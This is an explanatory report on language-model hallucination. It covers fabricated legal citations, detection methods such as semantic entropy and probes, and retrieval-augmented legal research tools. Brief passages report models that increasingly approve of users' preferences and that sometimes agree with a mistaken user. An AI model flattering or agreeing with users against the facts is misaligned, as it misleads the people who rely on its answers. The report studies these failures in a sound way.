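Suppose the third factor fell by 80% because models improved or lawyers checked more carefully, while AI use quadrupled and courts became twice as likely to identify invented material. The number of cases would still rise by 60% (0.2 × 4 × 2 = 1.6). The database also grows when its editor learns of older decisions.

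The count is a lower limit on how often this has happened in court. It leaves out fabrications that nobody caught, that a lawyer removed before filing, or that a judge noticed but didn't mention in a decision. Dividing it by the number of all court filings would not give a model's hallucination rate, because most of those filings may have involved no AI. The database does establish that warnings and penalties haven't stopped people from filing material they haven't checked.

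### Fewer invented references from new models, more in papers

Researchers have a similar problem with invented references, and one analysis directly compares older and newer models. UA.News' *Новые ИИ-модели почти перестали выдумывать академические ссылки*, a summary of a report in Nature, describes this analysis of 50 widely cited behaviours of language models that scientific publications had described between late 2022 and late 2025. For the analysis, researchers gave the prompts that had originally revealed these behaviours to 20 models released from mid-2024 to late 2026.

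The newest models rarely or never attributed information to nonexistent academic sources. Of 50 model behaviours described in published research, nearly half had mostly disappeared in newer models, on average about 16 months after publication. Models stopped overcomplicating simple maths problems about a month and a half after researchers described the behaviour, while a tendency to describe Black women as resilient disproportionately often lasted more than three years.

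Newer models approve of users' preferences more often, favour their own writing more strongly over text by people or other models, and are worse at producing random numbers. The first change could affect factual answers if it also makes models more likely to agree with users who are wrong, but approving of a preference is not the same as endorsing a false statement.

The analysis appeared in a blog post and has not been peer reviewed. Reusing the original prompts makes the models comparable, but developers are most likely to know about widely cited failures, and the published prompts may have ended up in training data. A model that no longer invents references in response to those prompts could still do so when asked about an obscure subject in different words.

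HalluHard gives some reason for caution, because models without web search often gave faulty references on its research questions. Newer models may do much better. HalluHard also counts real references with wrong details as failures, so it is a stricter test than one that checks only for made-up sources.

Maxim Topaz, who studies medical AI at Columbia University, responded to the analysis by pointing out that invented references in scientific papers have increased since 2023. He thinks the likely reason is wider use of language models, including older ones.

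Both trends can hold at once, for the same reason that court cases can multiply while models improve. Suppose that in one year 2% of papers had references supplied by a model, and 30% of those papers contained an invented one, so 0.6% of all papers were affected. If use later rose to 40% and the share of these papers with an invented reference fell tenfold to 3%, 1.2% of all papers would be affected, twice the earlier share. These numbers are made up, but the result doesn't require unusual assumptions.

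Publication delays widen the gap further. A paper can take months or years to go from draft to journal, so this month's issue may contain references from a model that its developer has since replaced. Authors may also copy an invented reference from an earlier paper, so a fabrication can spread without further use of a model.

### Why readers accept false answers

The lawyers in *Mata* failed to check, but most readers are in a harder position. They ask a model when they don't know the answer, so they have to judge its response by how it sounds.

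Steyvers and colleagues (2025), in *What large language models know and what people think they know*, measured how well people can tell whether a model's answers are correct. Participants saw questions with a model's answers and explanations, and estimated how likely each answer was to be correct. The researchers compared these estimates with the answers' accuracy and with the model's confidence, computed from its token probabilities.

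People overestimated the accuracy of answers that came with the model's default explanations. Their estimates were also worse than the model's internal confidence at separating right answers from wrong ones. Correcting the first problem would not correct the second. If someone gives every answer an 80% chance of being correct when only 60% are, lowering every estimate to 60% would remove the overestimate but would not help them tell which answers to check.

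Steyvers and colleagues found that longer explanations made participants more confident even when the answers were no more accurate. A longer answer may therefore look more helpful while giving readers unwarranted confidence. When the explanations were reworded to reflect the model's internal confidence, participants became better calibrated and better at telling right answers from wrong ones. This internal confidence was therefore a useful signal of reliability that the default wording did not convey.

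How a system words its doubt also matters. In *"I'm Not Sure, But..."* (2024), Sunnie Kim and colleagues asked 404 people to answer medical questions, with or without help from a fictional search engine that used a language model. When its answers contained first-person doubt, such as "I'm not sure, but...", participants trusted the system less, agreed with it less often and got more questions right. They seem to have improved because they accepted fewer wrong answers, though they still accepted some.

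An impersonal version, "It's not clear, but...", had weaker effects that were not statistically significant, possibly because readers take it as a remark about the state of medical knowledge but take "I'm not sure" as a reason to doubt this particular source.

Expressing doubt is useful when it happens more often on wrong answers, which requires a reasonably good estimate of when an answer is wrong. Neither experiment means that an assistant should hedge everything, because a warning on every answer doesn't help readers decide which ones to check, and people who see it constantly may learn to skip it. Preference learning may also make assistants less likely to express useful doubt, since the reward models that Leng and colleagues tested gave higher scores to answers with high stated confidence even when those answers were worse.

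## Can a false answer be detected from the model's own uncertainty?

Researchers can estimate which answers are wrong by measuring how uncertain the model was when it produced them. The methods differ in how much access to the model they need.

| Signal | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Confidence the model states in words | One reply |
| Agreement between repeated answers | Several replies to the same question |
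| Token probabilities | The probabilities behind the reply |
| Probability that the model's own answer is true | The token probabilities for a follow-up question |
| Probe | The model's activations, and answers labelled right or wrong |

Anyone can use the first two, even with a closed commercial model. Only people who have the model's weights can normally use a probe.

### From asking the model to reading its activations

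Asking the model for a confidence figure is the method that takes the least computation, but models often give high figures whether or not the answer is right. Leng and colleagues found that preference learning pushes these figures towards the top of the scale.

SelfCheckGPT, which Manakul, Liusie and Gales introduced in 2023, instead samples several responses to the same prompt and checks whether they contradict each sentence of the original. *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models* (2026) gives the rationale that a model's responses are more consistent when it knows the subject. If the original is a biography placing Marie Curie's teaching career at Oxford, but the other responses place it in Paris, the sentence about Oxford is suspect.

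*SelfCheck-Eval* includes a simpler version that counts how often the words of a response recur in the samples. Suppose the samples and the response contain 1,000 words in total, 300 of them different, with "Paris" appearing nine times and "Oxford" once. The method adds one to every count so that no word gets a probability of zero:

p(Paris) = (9 + 1) ÷ (1,000 + 300) ≈ 0.008

p(Oxford) = (1 + 1) ÷ (1,000 + 300) ≈ 0.002

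The lower probability makes "Oxford" more suspicious. But a correct detail that the other samples merely left out would look equally suspicious.

Token probabilities can give a confidence score from a single response. Multiplying them penalises long answers, since ten tokens with a probability of 0.9 each have a product of only 0.35, so researchers usually average their logarithms instead. MBZUAI's *A new approach to identify LLM hallucinations* describes using token probabilities to highlight individual doubtful claims in a long answer.

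These probabilities reflect uncertainty about both the facts and the wording. *Kernel Language Entropy* (2024) compares a model that names random cities with one that keeps rephrasing "It is Paris". A measure based on exact wording can assign both the same uncertainty, although the second model never changes its answer. *Inv-Entropy* (2025) also cites evidence that token probabilities dramatically understate uncertainty.

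In 2022, Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic proposed asking the model directly whether its own answer is true or false. The confidence score, called P(True), is the probability the model assigns to the token for "true", whereas stated confidence is a number the model writes out. The model can also be shown other answers it sampled for the same question, so that it can compare them with the one it is judging.

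A probe is a small classifier that predicts from a model's activations whether its answer is right, without asking the model a follow-up question. To train one, researchers collect the model's answers and label them right or wrong.

### Semantic entropy

Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, solved the problem of wording by measuring how widely repeated answers differ in meaning. Their method has three steps:

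1. Sample ten answers to the same question at a temperature of 1, so that the model can give different ones.
2. Group the answers by meaning. Two answers belong together if each implies the other in the context of the question. The researchers used GPT-3.5 to decide this, comparing each new answer with one member of each existing group.
3. Add up the probabilities of the answers in each group, rescale the totals so that they sum to one, and compute

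SE = −Σ p ln p

where p is the probability of a group and the sum runs over all groups. If the token probabilities are unavailable, p is simply the share of answers in the group.

Suppose someone asks a model for the capital of Canada ten times. Seven answers name Ottawa, two name Toronto and one names Montreal. Then

SE = −(0.7 ln 0.7 + 0.2 ln 0.2 + 0.1 ln 0.1) ≈ 0.80

If all ten answers name Ottawa, the entropy is 0, even if every answer is worded differently. If all ten name different cities, it is ln 10, or about 2.30. Entropy does not show which group is right, since seven answers naming Toronto and two naming Ottawa would also give 0.80.

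Farquhar and colleagues designed the method for errors they call confabulations, which are wrong answers that change with irrelevant details such as the random seed. When asked for the target of the cancer drug sotorasib, one model sometimes gave the correct answer, KRAS G12C, and sometimes gave KRAS G12D. Kim and colleagues' narrower definition would exclude this error because some of the model's answers are correct.

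The researchers tested six models, from the Llama 2, Falcon and Mistral families, on 400 questions from each of five datasets covering trivia, general knowledge, biology, Google searches and school maths. They scored each method by its AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen right answer gets a higher confidence score than a randomly chosen wrong one. A perfect detector scores 1, and random guessing scores 0.5.

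| Method | Average AUROC |
|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.790 |
| P(True), with other sampled answers and up to 20 worked examples | 0.698 |
| Entropy of the exact wording | 0.691 |
| Simple probe of the final activations | 0.687 |

These scores cover every kind of error, including misconceptions the model repeats, which semantic entropy cannot detect, so the method's score on confabulations alone should be higher. The models tested are now several generations old. P(True) improved with model size in this experiment, so it may trail semantic entropy by less in current models.

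Long answers need extra steps, because two biographies can differ by covering different parts of a life. Farquhar and colleagues had GPT-4 write biographies of 21 people, extracted 150 claims, and wrote questions that each claim would answer. The model then answered each question three times, and the researchers computed the entropy over these answers and the original claim. This method detected false claims better than asking GPT-4 whether each claim was likely to be true. It also takes a lot of computation, since a biography with 20 claims and two questions per claim would need 120 further answers.

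### What later methods change

The grouping step is one source of error. Asked when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service, Llama 2 sometimes answered 1 October 1998 and sometimes only 1998. The method put these answers in separate groups and wrongly flagged the answer. *Kernel Language Entropy* uses degrees of similarity instead of strict groups, so two answers that partly agree add less uncertainty than two that conflict.

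Another source of error is the small number of samples. Ten answers can miss possibilities that the model would have given in the next ten, which makes it look too certain. *Mind the Unseen Mass* (2026) corrects for this with the Good–Turing method, which Kalai and Vempala also used to estimate how many birthdays are missing from training text. *From Tokens to Semantics* (2026) gives one such estimate of the total number of meanings:

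K̂ = K × N ÷ (N − n₁)

Here K is the number of groups observed, N the number of answers, and n₁ the number of groups with only one answer. For the Canadian example, the estimate is 3 × 10 ÷ 9, or about 3.3, so the sample probably missed few meanings. If all ten answers differ, the formula divides by zero, and the method has to estimate the number of meanings from the similarities between answers. *Mind the Unseen Mass* reports that its correction helps most when there are very few samples.

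A model's answers may also vary because the question is ambiguous. An abbreviation such as PGGB may have several correct meanings, and a model that gives a different one each time is not necessarily wrong. Researchers at POSTECH, a South Korean university, have tried to separate ambiguity in the question from gaps in the model's knowledge, according to Kyunghyang Shinmun's *챗GPT는 왜 자신 있게 틀릴까···포스텍, AI 불확실성 진단 기술 개발* (2026). Their method extracts a summary of what the model has learned from examples in the prompt from its activations, and uses that summary to measure the two kinds of uncertainty separately. The distinction matters because a model should ask for clarification when a question is ambiguous, but search or decline to answer when it lacks the knowledge.

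Vipulanandan, Premaratne and Sarkar (2026), in *Semantic Uncertainty Quantification of Hallucinations in LLMs*, estimate how much the probability of each sampled answer would shift under a small disturbance. The calculation uses mathematics from quantum mechanics but runs on an ordinary workstation. The method moves unstable probabilities towards 0.5, the point of greatest uncertainty, and leaves stable ones nearly unchanged. It then groups the answers by meaning and computes a different entropy, −ln Σ p², which is about 0.62 for groups of seven, two and one.

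In 116 experiments on eight models, this method usually beat semantic entropy, P(True) and a simple probe. It also remained effective on versions of the models compressed to run on cheaper hardware. But the main results are win rates, which do not show how large the improvements were, and the models had only 1 to 13 billion parameters. The method also needs token probabilities, which many closed models do not provide.

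One of their examples shows how sensitive such scores are to how they are calculated. They asked a model ten times which oil producer is a close ally of the United States. It answered "Saudi Arabia" five times and named five other countries once each. The model gave "Saudi Arabia" a probability of about 58%, but the calculation adds that figure five times, once for each time the answer appeared. After rescaling, Saudi Arabia has 89% of the total before the adjustment for instability and 86% after it. The entropy, −Σ p ln p, is 1.50 if one simply counts the answers but 0.52 with the 89% weighting, so the same ten answers can look quite uncertain or fairly certain.

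### Probes of activations

Sampling ten answers multiplies the computation needed for a reply, and grouping them can take 90 further checks if they all differ. A probe needs only the activations from a single answer. In 2024, Kossen and colleagues trained probes to predict semantic entropy, which avoids repeated sampling once the probes are trained.

Orgad and colleagues reported in 2025 that information about errors is concentrated in the tokens that contain the exact answer, such as "Toronto" in "The capital of Canada is Toronto, I believe". They also found that probes trained on one task often failed on others, which suggests that models have no single internal signal for truth.

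The size of this loss depends on how different the new questions are. Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, trained probes on either trivia or science questions and tested them on both. For errors that varied between samples, the average AUROC was 0.91 on the kind of question used in training and 0.89 on the other. Both datasets consist of short factual questions, so this is an easy transfer. In Farquhar and colleagues' experiment, the simple probe also did worse on datasets it had not been trained on.

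Obeso and colleagues extended probes to long answers in 2025. They used a model with web search to label the names, dates and citations in these answers as real or invented, then trained probes on the activations at those tokens. The probes can flag an invented court case while the model is still writing, without splitting the answer into claims or sampling more answers. They detect only the kinds of detail they were trained on, so they could miss a false conclusion drawn from real names and dates.

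*Calibrating LLM Confidence by Probing Perturbed Representation Stability* (Khanmohammadi, Miahi and colleagues, 2025) measures how stable a model's activations remain when they are disturbed. This resembles the Miami method but uses the model's internal activations instead of its output probabilities.

### Turning a score into a decision

To use any of these scores, a system needs a threshold below which it abstains. Suppose a model would get 30 of 100 questions wrong and a developer wants it to answer only 70. A perfect detector would withhold all 30 wrong answers, while one that withheld answers at random would leave about 21 errors among the 70. An error-coverage curve plots the error rate against the share of questions answered. If the detector is useful, the error rate falls as the system answers fewer questions.

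Şenol (2026), in *When Should LLMs Abstain?*, measured several points on such a curve using only the model's stated confidence. In his method, Chain-of-Self-Questioning, the model first lists the information it needs to answer a question. It then rates its confidence in each item from 0 to 1 and answers only if the average reaches a threshold. If it rates two items 0.95 and 0.80, the average is 0.875, so it would answer at a threshold of 0.8 and abstain at 0.9.

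He tested eleven models on the multiple-choice version of TruthfulQA, with these average results:

| Rule | Questions answered | Wrong, as a share of all questions | Wrong, as a share of answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reason first, always answer | 100% | 13.1% | 13.1% |
| Threshold of 0.5 | 94.5% | 10.9% | 11.5% |
| Threshold of 0.8 | 93.7% | 10.5% | 11.2% |
| Threshold of 0.9 | 87.6% | 8.9% | 10.3% |

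Raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.8 changed little because few confidence ratings fell between the two. At a threshold of 0.9, the models had correctly answered 69% of the withheld questions when required to answer. Per 100 questions, the rule removed about four wrong answers and eight right ones, so it improves the total score only if the error penalty exceeds about 2.

The method did much better on 300 ordinary questions based on Google searches. Across five models, wrong answers fell from 41.2% to 27.4% of all questions, while right answers fell only from 58.8% to 55.6%. That trade is worthwhile if a right answer earns one point and a wrong answer loses about 0.25 points or more. One likely reason for the difference is that TruthfulQA tests popular misconceptions, which a model may state with confidence. But the second test also used written answers, and the extra steps may have helped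 the models find better ones.

The TruthfulQA figures also warrant caution, because eight of the eleven models, from the old Mistral 7B to GPT-5.5, scored between 89.0% and 89.2% when asked directly. Such different models are unlikely to have almost the same ability, so something about the test may explain the similar scores.

Detectors can become less useful as models improve. Suppose a detector flags 60% of wrong answers and 20% of right ones, which is about what an AUROC of 0.79 allows. If 400 of 1,000 answers are wrong, it flags 240 of them and 120 right ones, so two-thirds of its warnings are correct. If only 50 are wrong, it flags 30 of them and 190 right ones, so about one warning in seven is correct.

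### Thresholds with a guarantee

Conformal methods choose the threshold so that the error rate stays below a chosen limit. A developer collects n questions with known answers that played no part in training the model or the detector. For each possible threshold, the developer counts the wrong answers that the system would have given, k, and picks the lowest threshold at which this and every higher threshold satisfy

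(k + 1) ÷ (n + 1) ≤ α

where α is the highest acceptable error rate. With 999 questions and a limit of 5%, the system may give at most 49 wrong answers on the test set. With 99 questions it may give only four, because a smaller sample leaves more room for luck.

If new questions come from the same source as the test questions, the chance of a wrong answer to the next question is at most 5%, averaged over the possible samples of questions. This guarantee requires no assumptions about the model, and the confidence scores do not have to be calibrated. The guarantee still holds with a poor detector, but the system abstains on more questions.

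The limit applies to all questions, including those the system declines. If the system answers only half of them, up to 10% of its answers could be wrong. The limit is also an average, so a system can meet it with an error rate of 2% on easy questions and 20% on medical questions.

The guarantee fails when the questions change. A company might set its threshold with questions about its current products and then launch a new product with a similar name. When asked about the new product, the model could confidently give the old one's specifications, and the threshold would let those answers through. Şenol also leaves open whether a threshold chosen on one dataset will work on another.

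*Entropy Distribution as a Fingerprint for Hallucinations in Generative Models* (2026) describes a related method that needs only one response. It computes the average and maximum uncertainty across the response's tokens, finds each value's percentile among a set of reference answers, and takes the geometric mean of the two percentiles. An answer whose average is higher than 95% of the reference values and whose maximum is higher than 80% would score √(0.95 × 0.80), or about 0.87. Developers can choose their own definition of hallucination when they label the reference answers, but the score is only as relevant as those answers are to users' questions.

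A fixed threshold can also be fragile for answers with mid-range entropy. Vipulanandan and colleagues found that their adjustment changed entropy most between about 0.25 and 0.75. Answers in that range could easily fall on either side of a threshold, so they suggest using additional signals there.

### Errors the model repeats

Every method that compares repeated answers misses a falsehood that the model gives every time. Tan and colleagues measured how much this matters by comparing self-consistent errors, where 15 further samples all had the same meaning as the original wrong answer, with errors that varied. The table shows their AUROC figures, averaged over two sets of questions and four models with 7 to 14 billion parameters.

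| Method | Errors that vary | Errors repeated every time |
|---|---|---|
| Token probabilities | 0.75 | 0.56 |
| P(True) | 0.79 | 0.66 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.88 | 0.46 |
| Probe trained on the other dataset | 0.89 | 0.75 |
| Probe trained on the same dataset | 0.91 | 0.81 |

Semantic entropy did slightly worse than chance on repeated errors, but this follows almost directly from how the researchers selected them. An error that never varies has an entropy of about zero, which is lower than the entropy of right answers that vary. The drop for the other methods is more informative because it suggests that repeated errors resemble right answers in the model's probabilities and, to a lesser extent, in its activations. This is consistent with the high-certainty errors described in section 5.

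Across nine Qwen and Llama models with 1 to 72 billion parameters, larger models made far fewer errors that varied between samples, but about as many repeated errors, or slightly more. Repeated errors therefore made up a larger share of the larger models' errors. The researchers sampled at a temperature of 0.5, which makes answers vary less than the temperature of 1 that Farquhar and colleagues used, so some of the repeated errors might have varied at the higher temperature.

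Kalai and colleagues tested a two-answer check on SimpleQA. The test provides some evidence about newer models, because the errors that remain after the check are those where both answers agreed.

| Model | Wrong without the check | Wrong with the check | Share of errors that remained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 28% | 9% | 32% |
| GPT-5 | 44% | 14% | 32% |
| Grok 4 | 47% | 15% | 32% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 30% | 20% | 67% |

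Claude's share may be higher because it already abstained on about a third of the questions, which probably removed many of its less certain answers. Taking more samples would reveal more errors in all four models. A wrong answer with a probability of 60% has a 36% chance of appearing twice in a row, but only a 0.6% chance of appearing ten times. The table therefore gives an upper estimate of how many errors would go undetected with ten samples.

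Different models tend to repeat different errors. Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B repeated an error every time. Tan and colleagues therefore gave the question and the first model's answer to a second model, trained a probe on the second model's activations, and combined the two models' scores. On repeated errors, the average AUROC rose from 0.75 to 0.83 when probes were trained on one dataset and tested on the other, and from 0.81 to 0.86 when they were trained and tested on the same one. The second model only has to process the answer once, so this takes much less compute than sampling from both models.

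Much of the improvement seems to come from the second model's knowledge. On repeated errors in Qwen2.5-7B's answers to the science questions, the probe on that model's own activations scored 0.83. A probe on the activations of Llama 3.1 70B scored 0.87 alone and 0.88 when the two were combined. With Qwen2.5-72B as the second model, the best combination gave no weight to the smaller model's activations. For errors that a model repeats with confidence, a second source of knowledge helped more than a closer measurement of the first model's uncertainty.

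## How much do retrieval and web search help?

A model that confidently repeats a false answer needs outside information. Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) supplies it by searching a collection of documents for passages related to the question and adding them to the prompt. The model then answers from those passages. *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks* (Lewis, Perez and colleagues, 2020) named the method and combined a text-generating model with a searchable index of Wikipedia.

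### From question to cited answer

Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2024), in *Hallucination-Free?*, asked commercial legal research tools when the "undue burden" standard applies in abortion cases. US courts used to judge abortion restrictions by this standard, which came from the Supreme Court's decision in *Planned Parenthood v. Casey*. The Court overruled *Casey* in 2022, in *Dobbs v. Jackson Women's Health Organization*, so the standard no longer applies. A typical RAG system would handle the question in five steps:

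1. Before anyone asks anything, the software builds an index. It splits the documents into passages and converts each one into an embedding, a list of numbers. Texts with similar meanings get similar lists.
2. When the question arrives, the software converts it into an embedding too.
3. It ranks the passages by how similar their embeddings are to the question's, and keeps the best few.
4. It inserts those passages into the prompt, next to the question.
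5. The model writes an answer and cites the passages that support it.

A common measure of similarity in step 3 is the cosine of the angle between the two lists, where q is the question's embedding and d is the passage's:

similarity = (q · d) ÷ (|q| × |d|)

Real embeddings have hundreds or thousands of numbers, but two are enough to show a weakness. Suppose the question has the embedding (0.8, 0.6), an old opinion that applies the undue burden standard has (0.9, 0.4), and a passage from *Dobbs* has (0.5, 0.9). The old opinion ranks first, with a score of 0.97 against 0.91 for *Dobbs*, because the formula measures resemblance and doesn't measure whether an opinion is still good law.

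An error can enter at several points:

| What goes wrong | Effect on the abortion question |
|---|---|
| The search finds nothing relevant | The model gets passages about some other legal standard and answers anyway |
| The search finds an outdated page | The model faithfully summarises an opinion from before 2022 |
| The model ignores the passage | *Dobbs* is in the prompt, but the model gives the rule it saw more often in training |
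| The model misreads the passage | It takes the *Dobbs* opinion's description of the old rule for the current rule |
| The citation does not support the claim | The answer states the old rule and cites *Dobbs* for it |

Two of the tools made different mistakes about this standard. Lexis+ AI cited a real decision that still stands but relied on that decision's description of *Casey*, so checking whether the cited case was still valid would not have caught the error. Ask Practical Law AI presented the old standard as current law, even though it cited three articles that all discuss the end of *Casey*, one of which mentions the overturning of *Roe v. Wade* in its title. Its search had found the right information, so the mistake came after the search.

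Similarity search also returns results when no relevant document exists. When asked for notable opinions by Judge Luther A. Wilgarten, who is fictional, Lexis+ AI described a real case that another judge had decided. Magesh and colleagues suggest that the search returned this case because the plaintiff's name was William Luther and the order, about 900 words long, used the word "judge" nine times.

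### Legal research tools sold as reliable

Law is a good test of RAG because legal research vendors own large, well-kept collections of documents and made strong claims about the results. LexisNexis advertised "hallucination-free" linked citations. An executive at Thomson Reuters, which owns the legal database Westlaw, claimed in February 2024 that RAG cut hallucinations "to nearly zero" in one of the company's products.

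Magesh and colleagues tested three tools between March and May 2024: Lexis+ AI, Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research, and Thomson Reuters' Ask Practical Law AI, which searches only articles by the company's own lawyers. For comparison, they also tested GPT-4 without any documents. They publicly registered their 202 questions before the evaluation, so they could not select questions that the tools had answered badly.

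| Type of question | Number | Example |
|---|---|---|
| General legal research | 80 | Bar exam questions, or what a court decided in a given case |
| Specific to a place or time | 70 | Must employers in the Sixth Circuit accommodate a disability that makes commuting difficult? |
| Factual recall | 30 | Who wrote the majority opinion in a named case? |
| False premise | 22 | A request for a case supporting a rule that does not exist |

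People with legal expertise graded every response by hand. They counted a response as a hallucination if it contained a false statement or cited a source that did not support the claim. They counted refusals as incomplete, along with correct answers that lacked citations for their key claims. A fourth evaluator, who had not seen the original labels, regraded 48 responses and agreed with 85.4% of the labels.

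The results below are rounded. The hallucination figure for Ask Practical Law AI is the share left after subtracting the other two outcomes. The average length excludes refusals.

| Tool | Accurate | Incomplete | Hallucinated | Average length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 65% | 18% | 17% | 219 words |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 42% | 25% | 33% | 350 words |
| Ask Practical Law AI | 20% | 62% | 18% | 175 words |

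Lexis+ AI and Ask Practical Law AI had nearly the same hallucination rate, but only because Ask Practical Law AI so often gave incomplete responses. When incomplete responses are excluded, about 21% of Lexis+ AI's responses contained a hallucination, compared with 44% of Westlaw's and 47% of Ask Practical Law AI's.

Westlaw's longer answers gave it more chances to make a mistake. If Lexis+ AI made errors at the same rate per word but wrote 350 words instead of 219, its 21% would rise to about 31%. Length could therefore account for nearly half of the gap between the two tools.

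All three tools hallucinated less than GPT-4. For Westlaw and Ask Practical Law AI, this is weaker evidence that retrieval helps than it seems, because both also answered fewer questions than GPT-4, and the answers they did give were not significantly more trustworthy. The comparison may also overstate the tools' advantage. The researchers instructed GPT-4 to cite case law and not to hedge "unless absolutely necessary", which discourages a model without documents from abstaining. Lexis+ AI is the study's best evidence that a product with retrieval can answer more reliably.

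The tools did best on questions with a false premise. Lexis+ AI, for example, corrected a mistaken assumption about the time limit for a type of whistleblower lawsuit and cited the updated law. Grading was more generous on these questions, the only ones where a refusal counted as correct if it mentioned finding no relevant sources.

### What the vendors dispute

Much of the disagreement is about what counts as a "hallucination". One Thomson Reuters executive appeared to use the word only for cases, statutes or regulations that do not exist. LexisNexis released a second version of its tool after the test and restated that it promised linked citations free of hallucinations, not perfect answers. By that definition, a tool that linked every answer to the same real but irrelevant case would never hallucinate. A lawyer needs to know whether the case supports the argument, so the researchers' broader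 definition is more useful.

Thomson Reuters refused three requests for access to Westlaw's main tool, and the first results covered Ask Practical Law AI but not that tool. The company granted access only after those results came out. When the researchers then tested Westlaw's tool, it hallucinated nearly twice as often as the other two tools in the study.

Magesh and colleagues accept that their rates do not estimate how often lawyers see hallucinations in practice, and their questions may have been harder than a typical day's work. But they wanted to know whether RAG had solved the problem, and failures on ordinary bar exam questions are enough to show that it had not in 2024.

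The tools have changed since then, and newer figures come mostly from vendors. In November 2026 OpenAI introduced Astra for Law, which combines its GPT-6.2 Astra model with a legal search index and special instructions. According to Mint's *ChatGPT 6.2 Astra*, OpenAI claims that Astra for Law made 95% fewer material hallucinations per assignment than Claude Opus 5.5 on Harvey's LAB-AA, a set of 120 legal assignments. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* reports that a material factual error, such as an invented citation, reduces an assignment's score to zero on the main measure.

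The claim does not show how much retrieval contributed, because the two systems differ in their models and instructions as well. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* also describes a benchmark in which a model must find the relevant facts in source documents and apply them to a detailed brief, whereas Magesh and colleagues supplied no documents with their questions, so the tools had to find the law themselves.

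### Better search would fix only some of the errors

The three legal tools list the documents they retrieved, so Magesh and colleagues could compare these with the answers and infer why the tools hallucinated. The table shows how often each cause contributed to a tool's hallucinations. One hallucination can have several causes.

| Contributing cause | Lexis+ AI | Westlaw | Ask Practical Law AI |
|---|---|---|---|
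| Poor retrieval | 47% | 20% | 34% |
| Source does not apply (wrong court, place or law, or overruled) | 38% | 23% | 34% |
| Reasoning error | 28% | 61% | 49% |
| Agreeing with a mistaken user | 6% | 0% | 3% |

At most 43% of Westlaw's hallucinations involved poor retrieval or a source that did not apply. Even if better search had prevented all of those, the tool would still have hallucinated on about 19% of the questions. Its typical error was to misread a relevant document. One answer included the claim that a court had recognised players' full intellectual property rights in what they made in the online game *Second Life*, but in the cited passage the court was describing what the defendant, the game's owner, had announced.

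Better search would have helped Lexis+ AI more. When asked about the "moral wrong doctrine", which concerns mistakes of fact in criminal cases, it relied on a source about "moral turpitude", an unrelated legal term that sounds similar.

Some searches fail because finding the right documents requires reasoning about the question first. One bar exam question asks whether a court should grant an airline's motion to dismiss a lawsuit over a fatal crash. The question is about negligence, but Ask Practical Law AI retrieved documents about motions to dismiss in bankruptcy and patent cases.

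Adding more passages is not a safe remedy. Magesh and colleagues cite evidence that documents that only look relevant make answers worse. They also warn that when a special rule conflicts with a general one, the model may follow the general one even if the special rule is in the prompt, because it saw the general rule far more often in training.

### When the passages cannot answer the question

A developer deciding whether to improve the search or the model needs to know whether the retrieved passages contained enough information to answer the question. *Sufficient Context* (2024) gives a language model the question and the passages, and has it label the passages "sufficient" or "insufficient" for inferring the answer. In a separate step, a language model labels each response as correct, an abstention or a hallucination.

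Together, the two labels help locate the fault:

| | Correct | Abstains | Hallucinates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passages sufficient | The system worked | The model was too cautious | The model ignored or misread the passages |
| Passages insufficient | The model used its memory or guessed well | The model was right to abstain | The search failed, and the model answered anyway |

Better search or a model that abstained more readily could prevent errors in the bottom right cell. Preventing errors in the cell above it would require a model that reads more carefully.

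A passage can be sufficient to answer a question and still support a false answer. For example, a court opinion from before 2022 contains enough to answer a question about the undue burden standard, so an evaluator looking only at the question and the passage could reasonably call it sufficient, although the answer is out of date. A system that abstains only when its passages are insufficient would still give that answer.

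Nguyen and colleagues tested ten chat models and found that they did not reliably abstain when a question was unanswerable. Ask Practical Law AI was much more cautious, but its many incomplete responses made it less useful, and its remaining answers were no more reliable than GPT-4's.

### Models that decide when to search

The pipeline described so far searches once, before the model writes anything. *Active Retrieval Augmented Generation* (2023) describes an early alternative that searches during writing. The model drafts its next sentence, and if any token in the draft has a low probability, the system uses the draft to search for documents and the model rewrites the sentence. This avoids needless searches, but an error that the model makes with high confidence never triggers a search.

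Current assistants usually treat search as a tool. The model decides whether to search, writes its own query, reads the results, and can search again. Such an assistant could work out that the airline question is about negligence and then search for negligence law. It could also notice that an opinion dates from before 2022 and look for later decisions.

Letting the model choose whether and what to search creates new ways to fail. The model may be overconfident and answer without searching, or it may put a wrong guess into the query, as in Artificial Analysis' example of a search for "Multi Client Persistence". Errors can also add up over several searches. If an answer depends on four searches, each with a 90% chance of finding the right page, all four succeed only 66% of the time, unless the model notices a failure and tries again.

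Citations from these systems are more likely to lead to a real source than to support the claim, as results on HalluHard's research questions showed. Unsupported claims with real citations can do more harm than invented ones because they are harder to catch. A lawyer who looks up an invented case finds nothing, but has to open a real source and find the relevant passage to see that it doesn't support the claim. For example, Ask Practical Law AI answered that people under domestic violence restraining orders could be barred from buying guns in the Fifth Circuit. It cited a real article, which reported that the appeals court there had held the relevant federal law unconstitutional.

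### Checking a draft

A system can also check an answer for errors after writing it. In a method called chain-of-verification, the model writes a draft, lists questions that would test its claims, answers each question separately, and then revises the draft. For example, if the draft says Marie Curie taught at Oxford, one question might be where she taught. If the model now answers "Paris", it corrects the sentence.

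The model should answer these questions without seeing the draft, so that an earlier error does not lead to more errors. This can help a lot with false claims that the model rejects when asked about them separately, but it does not help when the model gives the same wrong answer every time.

Tool-based revision can catch some of those errors too. The system searches for evidence on each claim and rewrites only the claims that the evidence contradicts. This adds a second source of knowledge, but it also adds every weakness of retrieval. For example, an outdated page can cause the system to replace a correct sentence with a false one.

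Both methods require many extra steps for long answers. For a draft with 20 claims and one question per claim, chain-of-verification needs 22 more steps: one to write the questions, 20 to answer them and one to revise. A reviser that ran up to five searches per claim, as the SAFE checker does, could need 100 searches for the same draft.

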